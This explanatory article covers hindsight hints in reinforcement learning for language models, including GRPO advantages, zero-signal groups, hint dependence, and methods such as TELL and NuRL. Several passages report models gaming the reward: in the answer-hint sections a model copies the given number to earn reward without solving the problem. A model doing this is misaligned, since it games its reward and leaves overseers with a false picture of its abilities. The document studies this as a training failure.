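# Hindsight hints in reinforcement learning for language models

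## What a hindsight hint is

A hindsight hint is text, made from the known answer or solution to a problem, that researchers add to a language model's prompt during reinforcement learning to make the problem easier. They do this because, under the usual training method, the model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. The model gets no such hints after training, when people give it problems whose answers they do not have. Most of the work on hindsight hints dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

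A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Together, these distributions determine the probability of every complete response to a prompt. This distribution over responses is called the policy in reinforcement learning, though "policy" often refers to the model itself. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the policy, to make responses with high rewards more probable. The base model is the model before this training begins.

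### One training step

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The policy generates several complete responses to it, with enough randomness that they differ. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. An automatic check, the verifier, then gives each rollout a reward. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final answer and returns 1 if that matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer doesn't affect the reward.

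*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives an idea of the scale. Each step took 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and a rollout could run to 32,768 tokens, later to twice that. Training lasted 10,400 steps. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (DeepSeek's reward had a second part, for putting the reasoning inside set tags. The examples below leave it out.)

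What remains is to turn rewards into changes in the weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, boils the relevant family of methods down to a product of two things: the direction in which to move the weights so that a response becomes more likely, and a number for how good the response was. If the number is positive, the update makes the response more likely; if it is negative, less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second network about as large as the policy to help work that number out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others in its group. The number is then the rollout's advantage:

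$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar R$ is the mean reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result.

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. Correct rollouts get more weight when they are rarer. A single correct rollout among eight would get +2.65, while seven correct ones would get only +0.38 each.

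The exact figures depend on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Those above come from dividing by $G$ when computing the standard deviation, as in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Dividing by $G$ − 1 gives +1.62 and −0.54. Some versions, such as Dr. GRPO, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites, skip the standard deviation to reduce a bias. That would give +0.75 and −0.25.

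No choice of convention helps when all eight rollouts are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0, and the numerator of each advantage is 0, which makes all eight advantages 0. Eight correct rollouts give the same result, since each reward equals the mean. Both are zero-signal groups. The computer has generated eight long responses, but the rewards provide no direction for updating the weights. Many versions of GRPO also include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the base model. That penalty still affects the weights, but it contains no information about the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the book that includes Lambert's chapter, explains that a GRPO advantage depends entirely on a response's value relative to the other responses to the same prompt.

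To speed up training, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the weights after each. From the second batch on, the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO also clips the ratio to a band around 1 to limit how far one batch can move the policy. The two probabilities normally differ only because the weights have changed, but when hints are used, the prompts can differ too.

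### What the hint adds

Privileged information is information available in training but not when the model is in use. The correct answer is already privileged information in the loop above, because the verifier has it and the policy does not. A hindsight hint gives the policy some of that information, or something derived from it.

Here is an invented problem as a plain prompt:

> Find the number of ordered pairs (x, y) of positive integers with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12.

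And here is the hinted prompt:

> Find the number of ordered pairs (x, y) of positive integers with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12.
>
> Hint: Clear the fractions and collect the terms on one side. Then add a number to both sides so that the left side factors.

The person or program that wrote the hint had a reference solution, a worked solution known to be correct. It goes from xy − 12x − 12y = 0 to (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144, and then counts the 15 positive divisors of 144, one for each pair. The hint gives away the trick and keeps back both the 144 and the 15. (Current models solve this problem without help. The ones that call for hints are a good deal harder.)

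The hint changes only the text the model reads, which shifts the probabilities of the rollouts. A factorization that might turn up once in a thousand responses to the plain prompt might turn up twice in eight with the hint. The advantages are then +1.73 for the two correct rollouts and −0.58 for the other six, instead of all being zero. The task and the reward stay the same. A rollout that ends in 15 gets 1 and any other gets 0, with no bonus for following the hint. Liao and colleagues write the reward as a function of the problem and the response, not the hint. They also give every rollout in a group the same hint, so the advantage compares a correct rollout with others that had the same help.

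The shift can be large. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, took hard problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and gave the model opening stretches of a correct solution. The average reward rose from 0.091 with no help to 0.790 with the longest stretch. They also show how much hints can vary in content, using the task of proving that |a · b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖ for two vectors. Their light hint suggests considering ‖a − b‖² ≥ 0 and leaves the rest to the model. Their large hint lists every step, so the model only has to copy them. A verifier that checks final results would reward the copied proof and the worked-out one equally, although only the second is much evidence of a skill the model will still have without the hint.

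Researchers could use the reference solution more directly by training the model to reproduce it, which is supervised fine-tuning. This avoids the problem of zero-signal groups because it needs no successful rollouts, but Agrawal and colleagues object that it distorts the model's own style of reasoning. With a hint, the reference solution serves as context in the prompt and the policy still generates the response, which is the main appeal of the method.

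### Why "hindsight"

The writer of a hindsight hint already knows the answer. The central hypothesis of *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) is that recovering the idea behind a known solution is generally easier than discovering it from the problem alone. A model that cannot solve a problem may therefore still be able to write a good hint for it when given the solution.

The same paper warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. In the invented problem, "add 144 to both sides" is an obvious move to anyone who has seen the factored equation, but nothing in the original question suggests the number. Such a hint is correct and gets the model to the answer, but the model would have no reason to take that step unaided. The paper's prompts therefore instruct the model to avoid hindsight bias. The paper also acknowledges that ideas found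 in hindsight may not be suitable things for a model to predict from the problem alone. The training loop also generates several ideas for each problem and scores each one by whether the model can solve the problem with it. This filter is reasonable but imperfect. As the paper concedes, a high score does not prove that the idea helped, since the model may have ignored it and solved the problem directly.

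A hindsight hint can draw on later information other than a solution. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents, which are models that use software tools and converse with users. It uses the phrase "hindsight hint extraction" to mean reading what happened after a response and drawing advice from it. For example, a user's correction can become a hint for the response that prompted it. Under the instructions for this step, the hint writer must not treat a tool's output as something the agent should have known beforehand, because the output exists only because the agent called the tool.

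### Where the idea comes from

The term "privileged information" comes from Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. He first called it hidden information, and *A new learning paradigm* renamed it. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y) of a description and a label. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) uses triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is extra information about the example that a teacher provides only during training. The goal is still a rule that predicts y from x. In one of the paper's examples, the rule predicts the result of an operation from what doctors know beforehand, while x\* for past patients includes complications during surgery and symptoms in the weeks after it. In another, x is a biopsy image and x\* is the pathologist's written report. In a third, which is the closest to hindsight, the rule predicts whether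 a currency will rise, and x\* can be taken from what the market did next.

Vapnik and Izmailov expect x\* to reduce the number of examples needed. They base their argument on the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. If some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of examples. If no boundary does, the method must also estimate a "slack" for each example, which measures how badly that example violates the boundary, and the bound shrinks only as 1/√ℓ. By their estimate, the faster rate needs 320 examples where the slower one needs 100,000. A teacher who supplied the slacks would restore the faster rate. Real teachers do not know the slacks, but x\* can help to estimate them.

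In that scheme, x\* influences how the learner finds the rule but is never an input to the rule, so the rule cannot come to rely on it. A hint in a prompt is an input to the same policy that must later work without it. The policy can therefore become good at using hints without getting better at solving problems on its own, a failure known as hint dependence.

The word "hindsight" came to this literature from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed the same shortage of successes in robot arms that received a reward only for completing a task. It gives the example of a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net. A standard algorithm records a failure and learns little, although the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's method stores each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with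 a replacement, which in the simplest version is the state the attempt ended in. It recomputes the reward for the second copy, which now counts as a success. In one toy task, a program had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. A standard learning algorithm could do this for strings of up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with the replaced goals.

Hindsight Experience Replay changes the goal to fit an existing attempt, whereas a hint is used to generate a new attempt at the original goal. *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) identified a weakness in the older method. The robot would probably have acted differently if it had been pursuing the substituted goal, so the relabelled record overstates how likely those actions were. A hinted rollout is a genuine sample for the hinted prompt, but treating it as a response to the plain prompt overstates its likelihood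 in much the same way.

Researchers then extended the idea from goals to instructions in ordinary language. In *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Röder and Eppe (2022) took a simulated robot's unintended behaviour and supplied an instruction that the behaviour would have satisfied. When the system learned to write those instructions itself, learning performance improved by a third. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to language models. The model answers a question, a script rewrites the instruction to suit the answer, and the model is trained on the rewritten pair with ordinary supervised learning. For instance, an answer that ranks at about 75% of the training data could be paired with an instruction to produce an answer of that rank.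 Averaged over 12 reasoning tasks, the method beat PPO by 11.2% and training on correct answers alone by 32.6%.

Like a hint, hindsight relabeling changes the prompt, but it does so after the model has answered, and the new text describes the answer the model gave. That text doesn't help the model reach the correct answer. STaR, a fine-tuning method from 2022, is closer to current practice. It shows a model the correct answer and has it write the reasoning.

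### Names and placement

Papers use different terms for hints. Agrawal and colleagues use "privileged guidance", and others use "scaffolds" or "privileged prefixes". *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) contrasts hinted questions with plain ones, which is close to the usage here. *Teach to Learn* (2026) calls a group with no correct rollout "solve-none" and describes hint-based methods as solving such questions again with generated hints. The word "hint" is also used outside reinforcement learning. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), Li, Liang and colleagues give a frozen model the next action from a recorded demonstration as a hint and measure how much more probable the rest of the recorded turn becomes. They use the result to decide how strongly to train on that turn, but the model they train is never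 given the hint.

Methods also differ in where they place the hint, which affects training. Liao and colleagues append it to the question, making it part of the prompt. Other methods put the opening of a correct solution at the start of the model's response and let the policy continue from there. The response then contains tokens the policy did not choose, and whoever runs the training has to decide whether to reinforce them. Some methods leave these tokens out of the update, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that this does not solve another problem, which is that the policy still generates the remaining tokens conditioned on part of the solution.

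## What goes wrong when the model samples without help

When all eight rollouts in a group fail, whether the model needs a hint depends on why they failed. Success may be rare, but a larger sample would contain it. The model may favor one answer so heavily that it almost never gives the other, although it could easily write either. Or the model may have no realistic chance of success at any sample size.

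### When success is rare

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p on each try. Then G independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. In every other case the group is mixed and the advantages are not zero, so Liao and colleagues write the chance of a useful group as

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives the following figures. The last column is the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

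| Success rate p | All eight wrong | Mixed group | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 299 |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 33.7% | 59 |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 94.2% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 5 |
| 0.99 | about 0% | 7.7% | 1 |

When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is close to G × p. At p = 0.001, that is one group in 125, and each success takes a thousand rollouts on average. With the 32,768-token limit that DeepSeek used at first, those rollouts could total 33 million tokens. A hint that raises p to 0.3 makes 94% of groups mixed with the same number of rollouts. The chance of a mixed group is symmetric around p = 0.5, so a hint that raises p to 0.99 makes groups no more informative than they are at p = 0.01.

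Liao and colleagues stress that this problem comes from finite sampling. The model's true success rate still depends on its weights, so there is a direction in which to improve, but a group of eight samples rarely contains the evidence for it.

Training runs are also too short to rely on the model solving hard problems by chance. In their main experiments, Liao and colleagues drew 128 prompts per step from a set of 15,000 and trained for 500 steps, so each prompt came up about four times. With eight rollouts each time, the model made about 34 attempts at each problem over the whole run. A problem whose success rate stayed at p = 0.01 would have a 71% chance of never being solved, and one at p = 0.001 would have a 97% chance.

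They also counted the training prompts for which a model never produced a correct response. The last row shows SAGE, their own method, which gives hints for prompts where every rollout fails.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.9% | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 40.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| SAGE | 30.0% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

The size of the problem depends on the model as much as on the prompts. All three models had the same training set, which was easy for Qwen3-4B, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO also did better than the base models, presumably because progress on solvable problems carried over to some of the others. In the SAGE row, a problem counts as solved even if the model saw a hint, so the ten-point drop for Llama doesn't mean that Llama could solve those problems alone. Even with hints, Llama never solved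 30% of the training problems.

Training on a set of such problems can harm the model as well as waste computing time. Liao and colleagues collected 4,500 prompts that Qwen3-4B had never solved during an earlier run and trained the model on them without hints, using 32 rollouts per prompt. Test accuracy rose slightly and then fell. They argue that almost all the reward came from a few solvable prompts and that the model overfitted to those.

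### When the model leans toward one answer

A model can have a low success rate even when the right answer is easy to produce. Suppose a model has to label texts "AI-written" or "human-written". Random guessing would be right half the time. But if the model answers "AI-written" 95% of the time whatever the text, it will get a human-written text wrong in all eight rollouts with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. So about two-thirds of the groups for human-written texts, which are the ones that could correct the bias, produce no update.

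The remaining third may not help much either. Suppose half the training texts are AI-written. Groups for those texts are mixed just as often, but the occasional "human-written" verdict is wrong there, so the update makes it less likely. As long as the model treats both kinds of text alike, this cancels out the updates on human-written texts, which make that verdict more likely. The bias weakens only once the verdict starts to depend on the text.

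*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) used hints to address this fault. TELL is a detector of AI-generated text built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It copies out the document, marks the passages that suggest a human or an AI author, explains each one, and ends with a verdict, whereas most detectors return only a score. Creo and Ranganath wanted a professor who suspects a student of cheating to be able to check the evidence.

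TELL puts the document's true label into some of the rollouts during reinforcement learning. This was meant to address the concern that a model confident in a wrong label would produce rewards with too little variance to learn from, and that training might collapse. There would still be some variance because a second model also rates how credible each explanation is, so eight rollouts with the same wrong verdict would differ in reward. These differences could do harm by favoring the most persuasive arguments for the wrong conclusion.

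A label in the rollout helps only if the model uses it, and a model that is confident in its verdict might not. Creo and Ranganath trained TELL to follow the label during the earlier supervised fine-tuning, which also taught it the annotation format from 1,440 examples. They inserted a line such as "Text origin is human" into the model's reasoning and trained only on the verdict that followed. Each example had one version with the true label and one with the label flipped, and the training made the correct verdict more probable under the true label than under the false one. They aimed for the model to follow the label 99% of the time.

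With this habit, a human-written text that would have received eight "AI-written" verdicts receives some "human-written" verdicts from the rollouts that contain the label. These rollouts earn more reward, so the update reinforces them and the evidence they cite. On an AI-written text, the biased model is already right, so the label changes little. The two effects no longer cancel out, so the bias should shrink.

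A drawback of the scheme is that it can compare labelled rollouts with unlabelled ones. Liao and colleagues object to this kind of mixing in another hint method because it makes the meaning of the group average less clear. A rollout may score above average because it had the label, regardless of how good its reasoning is. The label also reveals the entire verdict, so the model only has to work out the evidence.

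Creo and Ranganath report a large improvement over this whole training stage. They measured it mainly by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. TELL scored 0.638 after fine-tuning and 0.927 after 310 steps of reinforcement learning. With the threshold set so that only 1% of human texts were wrongly flagged, the share of AI-written texts it caught rose from 0% to 63.8%.

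How much of this came from the hints is unknown, because Creo and Ranganath made several other changes at the same time, some of them aimed at the same fault:

- They chose training texts from the sources and genres where rewards varied most, moving on to harder ones over the first 50 steps.
- They stored up to 6,000 successful rollouts and reused them, until these made up half of each batch.
- They repaired rollouts with small formatting errors, after finding that a reward of 0 for such errors made training collapse.
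- They gave separate advantages to different parts of the response, so that a wrong verdict did not penalize the copied text.

The main paper and its appendices compare TELL with 15 other detectors and break the results down by type of text, but they don't include a run without the labels. Ordinary GRPO would probably have produced part of the gain on its own. TELL illustrates well why someone might want hints for a skewed model, but the paper doesn't measure how much the hints contribute.

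### When success is out of reach

A language model gives every finite response a probability above zero, but that probability can be too small to matter. If a proof needs ten ideas and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each, it will succeed on average once in ten billion attempts, and a million rollouts will have only a 0.01% chance of including a success. Researchers say that the solutions to such a problem are outside the model's support, meaning the set of responses it can produce in practice.

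A finite sample can't easily distinguish problems the model can't solve from those it rarely solves. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem "N-unsolvable" if N independent rollouts contain no correct solution. Of 2,000 competition problems, 147 were 64-unsolvable for Qwen3-1.7B, and most such problems gave no signal at any point in training. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. At 95% confidence, 64 failures rule out only success rates above about 4.6%.

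Still, problems that start out unsolved do tend to stay that way. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) tracks a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and splits its rising average score by initial difficulty. The hard problems were those the initial model failed in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch divided the rest evenly into a medium group, with an initial success rate of 3.8%, and an easy group, at 22.7%. Most of the improvement came from easy problems that the model went from solving sometimes to solving usually. After training, it still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. The model didn't train on these test problems, so a lack of training signal from them can't be the direct cause. The result shows instead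 that skill gained on other problems mostly didn't transfer to the hard ones.

Reinforcement learning seems to help with problems the model occasionally solves, but not with those it never solves. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026), a model wrote code describing digital circuits, and the problems it had solved less than 20% of the time gained the most from reinforcement learning. These included problems with occasional successes, which Noukhovitch's hard group left out, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Ten of the 156 circuit problems remained unsolved under every condition.

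Some problems have no recorded successes because responses reach the token limit before giving an answer, and these count as wrong however good the work is. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that between a tenth and a third of the gain from reinforcement learning came on problems where the base model had no correct response but had left some responses unfinished. When given 64,000 tokens, the base models solved some of the ones that the trained models got right, though fewer than half. In 57 of these problems the researchers could identify a step that decided the outcome, and in 56 of those the base model had already written that step in its own samples. A model can therefore have most of what it needs to solve a problem without any recorded successes, and such a problem may call for more tokens or a very slight hint.

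*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives a cleaner example of missing support. The model is given a list of which nodes connect in a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each, and must write out the path from the center to a given tip. A model that picked an arm at random and followed it without mistakes would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model used in the paper, never succeeded, so it must have been failing at something more basic than choosing the arm.

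They tried four training methods, three of which offer more than a reward for the final answer:

- Dr. GRPO, the plain method, had nothing to work with, since every reward was 0.
- VinePPO scores each step of a response by sampling new continuations from before and after it and comparing their success rates. No continuation ever succeeded, so every step scored 0 too.
- Rewarding Progress scores steps in a similar way but uses another model, a "prover", to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could already solve 65% and 85% of these graphs, and about half the steps or more then got non-zero scores. The policy still didn't learn, and often ended up repeating characters until it ran out of room. They suspect that the provers worked too differently from the policy.
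- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety. With failure almost certain, it put very large weights on making the wrong responses less likely, and this too led to repeated characters.

All four methods finished with a success rate of zero, even though Prakash and Buvanesh ran VinePPO and Rewarding Progress for about five times as long as the other two. On a smaller star, with three arms of three nodes, the model started at about 20% and all four methods learned the task. This makes a simple programming error unlikely, though they had to write their own versions of several methods. The prover result is the most interesting one for hints because it suggests that a non-zero signal is not enough if it comes from behavior too far from the model's own.

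### The distribution a hint approximates

What training lacks in all these cases is a supply of the model's own successes. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to problem x, and R(y) for the reward, 1 or 0. The distribution of the policy's responses conditional on success is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, R(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, R(y')$$

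Multiplying by R(y) removes every wrong response, and dividing by the success rate p(x) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If one correct response was twice as likely as another before, it still is.

This distribution matters because of how it relates to the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the success rate fastest:

$$\nabla p(x) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = p(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

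The expectation on the right is the average direction that makes samples from π\* more likely. So if one could train the policy to imitate samples from π\*, the weights would on average move in exactly the right direction for the plain prompt. The factor p(x) in front adds a further problem when the model seldom succeeds, because it makes the gradient of the average reward small even with unlimited sampling.

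The straightforward way to draw from π\* is to sample rollouts and keep the correct ones, but this takes 1/p rollouts per success on average, which is too many when p is small. Sampling with a hint h takes fewer rollouts but changes the distribution. Keeping the correct rollouts from π(y|x, h) gives a distribution proportional to π(y|x, h) R(y). This equals π\* only if the hint raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which no real hint does.

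In the earlier invented problem of counting the pairs with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, the model can factor the equation, as the hint recommends. It can also try each x from 13 to 24, find the eight values that give a whole number y, and count the seven pairs with different numbers twice, which makes 15. If the model's rare unaided successes mostly come from trial, samples from π\* would mostly show trial, while nearly all the hinted rollouts would show factoring. Factoring may be the better method, but the model may be much further from using it unprompted.

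Some hinted successes would almost never occur without the hint. A response that begins "Following the hint, add 144 to both sides" can be correct, but π\* gives it almost no weight because the model would almost never write it from the plain prompt. Training on many such responses can cause hint dependence. In TELL's case, π\* would consist of rollouts in which the model's own reading of the text led to the right verdict, whereas in a labelled rollout the model starts from the verdict and looks for evidence to support it.

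The hint also affects the failed rollouts. When a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, GRPO makes the incorrect ones less likely, but the mistakes a model makes with a hint may differ from those it makes without one.

But π\* is only as good as the verifier. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about one time in a thousand. If the model's success rate on such a problem is 0.001, its successes may be mostly lucky guesses, and π\* would reproduce them. Rollouts guided by a sound solution could then be better training data than samples from π\*, provided the model follows the hint's reasoning instead of just reaching the right number.

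### Remedies that need no hint

The simplest response to zero-signal groups is to discard them and sample other prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. This saves computing time on the update, but the model learns nothing from the discarded problems. Liao and colleagues note that it shifts training toward easier prompts, which the model already sometimes solves.

Prakash and Buvanesh had better results from changing the training data. When they mixed the ten-armed graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones with plain Dr. GRPO, which had failed before. The prover that could solve 65% of the large graphs had trained only on the five-armed ones. This suggests that most of the skill carried over before the model had earned any reward on the harder task.

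Easier problems helped only if they were of the right kind. Graphs with two arms of five nodes didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit. Graphs with five arms of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up an entry in the list, without backtracking. In both runs the training reward levelled off near 0.5, since the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. But when Prakash and Buvanesh combined both sets with the five-by-five and ten-by-ten graphs in equal parts, the model learned all four. They advise including every available difficulty, to avoid having to guess in advance which one will work.

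They explain the result in terms of skills, such as following a branch to its tip and coming back. Once the model has learned these skills from easier problems, it searches among sequences of skills instead of sequences of tokens, and a correct response to the hard problem becomes likely enough to be sampled. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one artificial task and one small model, as they acknowledge. The task is also unusually convenient because a program can generate star graphs of any size. For a hard olympiad problem, someone would have to find or write a series of easier versions that exercise the same skill.

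Further sampling requires no new data. Noukhovitch's method, Never Give Up, keeps sampling hard problems that ordinary training would leave behind, and Noukhovitch applied it to both mathematics and code. Any success it finds is a true sample from π\*, written by the policy from the plain prompt, so there is no hint to wean the model off later. But finding a success can take many rollouts. About 300 are usually enough at p = 0.01, and about 3,000 at p = 0.001 (last column of the first table). If sampling for one problem continues while the model trains on others, the success may also be stale, because an earlier version of the policy may have written it.

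*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to find small objects in large, cluttered images. Accuracy on hard images rose from 42.5% to 53.8% within ten steps but had fallen to 50.0% by step 200. The paper attributes the plateau to the scarcity of rewards on hard images, but giving the harder problems more rollouts did little to get past it. Many of those problems may have been beyond the model's ability, not just rarely solved, in which case a few times more rollouts would make no difference.

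For a skewed classifier, extra sampling is a reasonable first step, since 59 rollouts are enough to find a success at p = 0.05. It would be hopeless for the proof that needs ten ideas. For that proof, the model needs either easier problems that teach the ideas separately or a hint that supplies some of them. Making the hint requires only a reference solution, which many training sets already include. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test hints and deliberately ruled out fine-tuning on worked solutions, so their experiment doesn't show whether hints or fine-tuning would raise a model's success rate above zero with less effort.

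## Turning the correct answer into a hint

One reference solution can yield many hints, ranging from ones that solve the problem to ones that barely narrow the search. The table lists five hints, from most to least revealing, for the earlier problem of counting the ordered pairs with 1/x + 1/y = 1/12. The reference solution factors the equation as (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144 and counts the 15 divisors of 144. The last hint is a response to an attempt in which the model tried every x from 13 to 24, found the eight that work and answered 8.

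| Form | Hint | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | The answer is 15. | Finding a derivation, or just copying the number |
| Opening of the solution | Multiply by 12xy to get 12x + 12y = xy. Rearrange to xy − 12x − 12y = 0 and add 144 to both sides. | Factoring the left side and counting divisors |
| Plan | Clear the fractions. Make one side a product and the other a constant. Count the ways to split the constant into two factors. | Finding the constant, the algebra and the count |
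| Abstract cue | Equations in whole numbers are often easier when one side is a product. | Everything except the choice of technique |
| Comment on a failed attempt | Your eight solutions are right, but the question asks for ordered pairs. | Counting again |

A hint that contains only the correct answer gives the model the result but not the method. If the verifier checks only the final number, the model can write 15 and get the reward without solving the problem. When the reward also depends on something else, as it did for TELL, the model has to do more than copy the answer.

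The opening of a solution is the easiest hint to make, because a program can cut the solution at any point. *QuestA* describes a method that adds such partial solutions to the question during training. But the length of an opening is a poor guide to how much it reveals. In this problem, clearing the fractions is routine algebra that the model could do anyway, and adding 144 is the one step it is likely to miss. Moving the cut from just before that step to just after it reduces the remaining work from nearly the whole problem to little more than arithmetic.

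A plan outlines the whole solution without the calculations, while an abstract cue names a technique and leaves the model to work out how to apply it. Writing either one takes some understanding of why the solution works, so a program can't produce it just by cutting out part of the solution.

A comment reveals the least about the reference solution, but it may leave the model very little to do, because the model has already done most of the work in its attempt. A comment would have helped much less if the model had guessed 12 at random. Comments can also only be written after the model's attempt, whereas the other four hints can be prepared before training starts.

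### Who writes the hint

The hint writer can be a person, a stronger model, or the policy itself after it has seen the answer. People have already published solutions to many competition problems, so human-written openings take little extra work. A training set may contain ten thousand problems, each needing its own cue, so researchers usually have a model write the cues. Some also train the hint writer, rewarding it for hints that lead to correct solutions.

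The choice matters because text unlike the policy's own can destabilize the update, most directly when solution text goes into the response. Suppose another model wrote the solution and gave one of its words a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives that word 0.001. The importance ratio is then 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the update barely reinforces the word. Other words may have ratios far above 1, where clipping blocks the update. If a person wrote the solution, there is no probability to divide by, so whoever runs the training has to assume one.

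Even though the policy generates the whole response, a hint in the prompt may lead it to write steps it would almost never write from the plain prompt. If the update then treats the response as an answer to the plain prompt, extreme ratios appear again. This should be less of a problem when the hint is in the policy's own words, which is one argument for letting the policy write it.

### Hints the policy writes for itself

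*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, a method for turning answers into hints. It needs only questions and correct answers, not reference solutions. The policy first reads a question and a message from someone who knows the answer but not why it is right, then explains the answer step by step. Next, acting as a tutor, it uses the question, answer and explanation to write a short hint about the core concept, such as a formula or lemma. The prompt forbids detailed steps, calculations and the final answer in the hint. The policy writes eight hints for each question before training begins.

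Training starts with plain GRPO, which runs until neither the training reward nor the validation accuracy has improved for ten steps. Chen and colleagues then remove the problems that the model solves in all eight attempts and switch to NuRL. Each remaining problem gets eight plain rollouts, and the program uses a hint only if all eight fail. It then picks one of the eight hints at random and generates eight new rollouts, seven with the hint appended to the question and one without.

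One of the eight rollouts uses the plain prompt in case the hint makes all the others succeed. If all eight were correct, the group would again provide no learning signal, but the model has just failed the plain prompt eight times and will probably fail it again. If the seven hinted rollouts succeed and the plain one fails, each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The group then provides a learning signal, although the difference in reward may reflect only which rollouts had the hint.

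Chen and colleagues tested the trained models without hints on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. In another version, o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the hints. OctoThinker is a Llama model with extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

| Average accuracy | Plain GRPO | NuRL, own hints | NuRL, o4-mini's hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.87% | 37.49% | 39.31% |
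| OctoThinker-3B | 42.63% | 44.38% | 45.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.31% | 80.10% | 80.68% |

The gains from self-written hints are consistent but small. Plain GRPO had 16 rollouts per question throughout, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gains. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen gained least because it already solved most of the training set, which left fewer than 2,000 problems for the second stage.

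They also compared four kinds of hint, all written by the policy. Abstract cues gave the best test accuracy, followed by the first quarter of the steps in a solution, full explanations, and the bare answer. The prompt with the bare answer instructed the model to reason for itself and not accept the answer blindly, but the model often learned to repeat the number anyway, which was useless on test questions.

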